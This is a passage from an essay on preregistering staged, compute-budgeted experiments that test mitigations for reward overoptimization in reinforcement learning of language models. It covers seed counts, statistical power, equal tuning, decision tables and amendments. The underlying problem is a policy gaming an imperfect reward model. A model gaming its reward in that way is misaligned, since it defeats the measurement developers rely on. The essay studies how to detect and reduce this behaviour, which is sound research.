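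Liu and Tan's rule has only two outcomes, pass or fail. To pass, their method had to beat the baseline by at least 0.8 points on average, with two kinds of interval above zero. If it had failed, the verdict alone wouldn't have shown whether the method was useless or the measurements were too noisy.

Fischetti (2026), in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, studied whether a model can take several training steps on the same batch, and whether the extra steps this requires become fewer as batches grow. He preregistered the conditions under which the data would support the hypothesis, refute it or do neither. He also committed to calling the study inconclusive rather than negative if the difference he was testing varied between seeds by more than a stated amount. A mitigation study needs the same rule, because a small budget will often produce noisy results that look like failures of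 the mitigation.

### When the study shrinks or the runs fail

One of Naboulsi's predictions was that post-training would increase invented citations most on questions about obscure but real publications. With the planned 23 models from six families, the test had a 97.5% chance of detecting the registered effect. Naboulsi collected only 12 models from three families, which cut that chance to 73%, or 54% at the strictest threshold that the correction for multiple tests could impose. The test did not detect the effect, and Naboulsi concluded that the study was too small to settle the question.

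Naboulsi then added three of the missing models under a rule fixed before those models had produced any responses. This raised the chance of detecting the effect to 83%, but the result was again not significant, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction. This second null result is better evidence against the prediction than the first, although the chance of detection was still only 69% at the strictest threshold.

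The group should state in its plan what it will cut if it loses part of its compute, and how much statistical power each smaller version of the experiment would have. In the 60,000-hour example, it would first shorten its longest runs. It would cut seeds from the main comparison last, because the verdicts depend on them.

Some registered plans turn out to be unworkable. Naboulsi promised intervals from 10,000 simulated datasets, then measured the computation and found it would take about 19,200 worker-hours. Fischetti registered a rule that excluded any case where the best learning rate lay at the edge of the range he had tried. Only two rates went forward to his final runs, so the best was always at an edge and the rule as written would have excluded every case. He applied it to the earlier, wider search instead and recorded the change before analysing the runs it affected. A group can catch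 both kinds of mistake by running its whole analysis on made-up data before it registers the plan.

Liu and Tan used a program to handle failed runs. It identified infrastructure failures, such as running out of memory, from error messages that contain no scores, and restarted the same seed up to twice. If training itself failed, it moved on to the next of twelve backup seeds. A mitigation study should copy the restarts but not the seed replacement. If an arm diverges in one run out of five, the divergence is a result, and replacing that run would make the arm look stable.

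Liu and Tan first registered a comparison with nine seeds, which narrowly failed their decision rule. A day after registering it, they registered a revised method with 18 seeds, calculated from the hash (a short fingerprint) of the first file so that nobody could suspect them of choosing lucky ones. The revised method passed the same rule with a gain of 0.916 points, but the unrevised method gained 1.137 on the same seeds, so the revision didn't cause the improvement. They disclosed all of this, but a reader who saw only the second file would have counted one attempt instead of two, so every registration should list the earlier ones on the same question.

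### Equal tuning for every arm

In 2018, Fischetti and his colleagues proposed reusing batches. A year later, other researchers objected that the 2018 experiments had tuned neither the method nor the baseline. This made the comparison unfair, because taking four steps on the same batch resembles taking one step with a learning rate four times as high. Fischetti therefore ran a new comparison in 2026, tuning the learning rate separately for each method and batch size and trying the same number of rates for each method. He concluded that reuse saves neither time nor energy, and that it saves data only with large batches.

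He places this protocol in the tradition of AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms from the industry consortium MLCommons. In that tradition, researchers tune the baseline as well as the new method, compare methods by the resources needed to reach a fixed target, and report speed-ups at a budget that both methods actually use. A mitigation study can adopt the tuning and budget rules directly. The fixed-target comparison suits it less well, because a policy may pass the target and then decline.

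Twelve settings per arm is a modest search. If the group draws them at random from a sensible range, there is a 93% chance that at least one falls in the best fifth of the range and a 46% chance that at least one falls in the best twentieth. Fischetti tried four learning rates, each about three times the one before, so he could locate the best rate only to within a factor of about three. His baseline did best at the same rate for all three batch sizes, although the largest batch was sixteen times the smallest.

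Trying the same number of settings for each method favours methods with few hyperparameters. SignCert-PO needs a suitable KL penalty as well as its own hyperparameters, while a length correction may need only one. This bias is reasonable, since a developer who adopts the more complicated method will have to tune it too.

Chance inflates the winning setting's score, as it does for the best of many mitigations. If twelve settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.16 too high on average. Reveron-Fonseca therefore excluded the seeds he used for tuning from every later evaluation. The mitigation study should do the same with its tuning seeds and prompts.

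### Four stages

| Stage | Arms | Runs per arm | GPU-hours per run | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose settings | 8 | 12 settings | 25 | 2,400 |
| 2. Eliminate arms | 8 | 5 seeds | 250 | 10,000 |
| 3. Compare | 4 | 3 seeds | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| 4. Test a forecast | 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Reserve | | | | 3,600 |
| Total | | | | 60,000 |

Each stage tests fewer arms for longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, from Meta, used a similar approach. It first varied one design choice at a time in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and extended training only when a change proved stable. It then combined the best choices and removed them one by one in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. In the example here, stage 1 uses the testbed's 4-billion-parameter policy and the later stages use its 14-billion-parameter one, so the study doesn't test larger policies.

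**Stage 1** picks the best setting for each arm and eliminates none. Four of the mitigations (the ensemble, PIRA, the length correction and the information bottleneck) change only the reward model, so best-of-n can screen their settings without training a policy. At the rate Coste and colleagues estimated, 25 GPU-hours is enough for about 450 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or to each of 250 prompts if the larger policy takes four times as much compute to run.

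With 450 draws, the screen is less likely to reject a strong setting for starting slowly. In the first best-of-n example, the slower curve is already ahead at 450 draws, 1.30 to 1.24.

Best-of-n has no learning rate, so these four arms test eight of their twelve settings with best-of-n and the other four in short reinforcement learning runs. The baseline and the remaining arms act during training, so they test all twelve in short runs. Every arm still gets 300 GPU-hours. Zheng and colleagues found that the best batch size also grows with compute, so the plan should include a formula for adjusting it in the longer runs.

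**Stage 2** keeps the two mitigations with the highest average gold reward. With five seeds per arm, we can reliably detect a difference between two arms only if it is at least about 1.8 times the standard deviation between seeds, so this stage ranks the arms but draws no conclusions about whether they differ. A mitigation that is one standard deviation better than six equal rivals will finish in the top two about 92% of the time. If it is only half a standard deviation better, that falls to about 66%.

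All arms share the same five seeds, which fix the order of the prompts and the random numbers used for sampling. If a seed that is easy for one arm is easy for all of them, the differences between arms vary less than the scores do. Pairing takes no extra compute, but it may not help much. Reveron-Fonseca trained both of his networks on the same 30 seeds. Their scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds, so the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points if sharing seeds had no effect. His estimate that 43 paired seeds can detect a 5-point gap implies a standard deviation of about 11.7 points, so pairing hardly helped.

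Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different models, because small differences in how GPUs round numbers are enough to make the runs diverge. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated a pretraining run with its original seed and gave all the resulting models the same safety training. Models from the repeated runs agreed on which jailbreak prompts worked only slightly more (a correlation of 0.84) than models from different seeds did (0.81). The group should therefore choose its number of seeds on the assumption that pairing runs by seed gives no benefit.

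**Stage 3** compares the baseline, the two survivors and one of the five eliminated mitigations, drawn at random. The random arm tests whether results at 250 GPU-hours predict those at 2,000. To keep anyone from influencing the draw, the group registers a random order of all seven mitigations at the start and uses the first one that stage 2 eliminated.

One random draw from the eliminated arms is a weak check on stage 2. If stage 2 wrongly eliminated one good mitigation, the draw has a 20% chance of picking it. If it wrongly eliminated three, the draw will miss them all 40% of the time. The check becomes much stronger if many groups use it. If 30% of eliminated arms were good, the chance that ten studies would draw none of them is under 3%. The random arm uses 6,000 GPU-hours, enough to run a fourth seed in each of the other three arms. The extra seeds would narrow the intervals by less than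 a fifth, so the random arm is a better use of the compute.

**Stage 4** trains the baseline and the best arm once each for 10,000 GPU-hours. One run per arm isn't enough to measure how much results vary between runs. Chang and colleagues estimated that comparing two pretraining datasets by training one model on each ranks them in the wrong order about 23% of the time, and 15% of the time when the true difference is at least 2 points. Choosing a winner from two single runs in a mitigation study would be similarly unreliable.

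The group can instead use the two runs to test a forecast. After stage 3, and before the long runs start, it fits a curve to each arm and registers the predicted gap, with a range, at 4,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours. The 4,000-hour forecast doubles the compute and should hold if the method works as it did in the Meta experiments. The 10,000-hour forecast extrapolates to five times the compute and could easily fail. If gold reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A predicted gap of 0.35 therefore has a two-standard-deviation range of at least 0.07 to 0.63. A gap of 0.1 would be consistent with that forecast, but a mitigated run that finished behind the baseline would contradict it.

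The long runs can also reveal late failures. In the Meta experiments, two recipes became unstable, and a study that ended at 2,000 GPU-hours would have missed both.

The reserve would cover one replacement run in stage 3, six in stage 2 and four in stage 1. That is a small margin, because a campaign can grow well beyond its first estimate. Fischetti first estimated 73 GPU-hours for three seeds, but the full campaign, with eight seeds and several added experiments, took about 317. The mitigation study should budget pilot runs separately and save checkpoints in the long runs often enough to resume after a crash, since the reserve is too small to replace a long run.

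### What each result would allow

| Result | What the group can claim | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| A survivor shows a useful gain and the random arm doesn't | The mitigation raises the peak for this policy at 2,000 GPU-hours | Runs stage 4 |
| The stage 4 gap then falls inside the forecast range | One pair of runs agreed with the forecast at five times the compute | Recommends a trial on a larger policy |
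| The stage 4 gap falls outside the range | The gain at 2,000 GPU-hours stands, but the forecast failed | Looks for the cause in the logs |
| Both survivors show no useful gain | Early stopping is about as good at this scale | Ends the study |
| Neither survivor shows a useful gain and at least one has no verdict | Only the intervals | Spends the stage 4 hours on five new seeds for the baseline and the better undecided survivor |
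| The random arm shows a useful gain | The 250-hour ranking was a poor guide, so every eliminated arm is still open | Spends the stage 4 hours on the other four eliminated arms, two seeds each |
| The baseline's gold reward never peaks | Nothing about overoptimization, because none occurred | Reports that it found no peak |

If several rows apply, the lower one decides what happens next.

With three seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds, a mitigation with no true effect would end without a verdict about 70% of the time. The interval extends about 0.19 on either side of the average, so a mitigation needs a measured average advantage of at least 0.19 to show a useful gain. It has to trail the baseline by more than 0.06 before the group can report no useful gain. A mitigation with a true advantage of 0.35, as in the first best-of-n example, would show a useful gain about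 96% of the time, but one with a true advantage of 0.10 would only 19% of the time. Because there are two survivors, the plan should also correct for the extra chance that one wins by luck, which widens the intervals a little more.

Five new seeds would improve this, but the group has to analyse them separately from the old ones, because it picked the arm for doing well on those. The interval would then extend about 0.15 on either side. If seven groups ran the same stage 3 with different seeds, they would have 21 seeds per arm in total. The result would then be inconclusive only for average advantages between about 0.06 and 0.125.

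The group should publish every registered prediction beside its result, including the predictions that failed. Chang and colleagues do this in two tables, with a column for their interpretation of each result. They had predicted that the choice of pretraining data would affect which jailbreaks work at least as much as the random seed does, but the seed had the larger effect. They also discount one prediction that succeeded. They had predicted that similar attacks would swap places in the ranking at least twice as often between separately pretrained models as between models sharing one pretraining run. The measured ratio was 3.1, but their registered way of grouping the attacks had inflated it, and a different grouping gave 1.5. They also list every later change to a rule and every analysis they chose after seeing the data.

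### Who tunes and who runs

Each method could be tuned by the team that developed it. That team knows which settings matter, and it couldn't later blame a poor result on someone else's tuning. Each team would get 300 GPU-hours for tuning on the development prompts and submit one final configuration by a fixed date.

Every team benefits if the baseline is weak, so the testbed's maintainer should tune it, with the published reference setting as one of the twelve settings tried. Teams may also have spent months tuning their methods on the public testbed before the study began. The study can't undo this advantage, but it can reduce it by starting from a new checkpoint, and it can ask each team to report how many GPU-hours it has already used.

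Several groups can share the runs by dividing them by seed. In stage 2, each of five groups would train all eight arms with one seed, which takes 2,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on four GPUs. In stage 3, each of three groups would need 8,000 GPU-hours, or 12 weeks on four GPUs. If one group has faster hardware or a different library version, the difference affects every arm for that seed. Dividing the work by arm would be a serious mistake, because nobody could then separate the effect of the mitigation from the effect of the machine. Fischetti followed the same principle when new hardware became available near the end of his study. He moved one complete set of runs to it, including every method he meant to compare, and left the rest where they were.

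The maintainer should wait until a stage is finished and then score all its saved responses in random order with a frozen gold model. Naboulsi's language-model judge changed partway through the work. The share of citations it labelled as invented rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. If each group scored its own runs, or one group scored the arms one after another, a similar shift could look like an effect of a mitigation.

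### Whether registration slows research

The paperwork for preregistration takes little time compared with the experiments. This matters because new models and methods appear every few weeks, and researchers may object that a plan written in January will be out of date by the time the last run finishes. Liu and Tan registered their second plan one day after the first, while stage 3 in the example takes three groups 12 weeks. Peer review of a plan before the work starts can take months, but a time-stamped file doesn't need it.

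A plan can also change while the study is running. Fischetti dated each amendment and disclosed that he had looked at unfinished results twice, once with three of the eight seeds complete and once with 106 of the 144 runs complete. The second look gave him the idea for two further experiments, which he registered separately. Neither look changed the rules for his main test. Reveron-Fonseca added several arms after seeing results and labelled them exploratory, so they could receive no verdict. Those arms supplied much of his evidence that the network with memory used it mostly to keep track of time. A mitigation published halfway through the study could also be added as an exploratory arm, then tested properly in the next study.

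Groups that worry a public plan would give away their ideas can first publish only a hash of the file, then release the text with the results. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded a hash of his plan, but only in his own logs, so outsiders have to trust him about the date.

Registration delays announcing a winner after a single promising run. Researchers can still invent and debug mitigations informally, and registering a plan for that work would waste time. They need a registered plan when they claim that one method beats another, because other groups may use tens of thousands of GPU-hours based on that claim.
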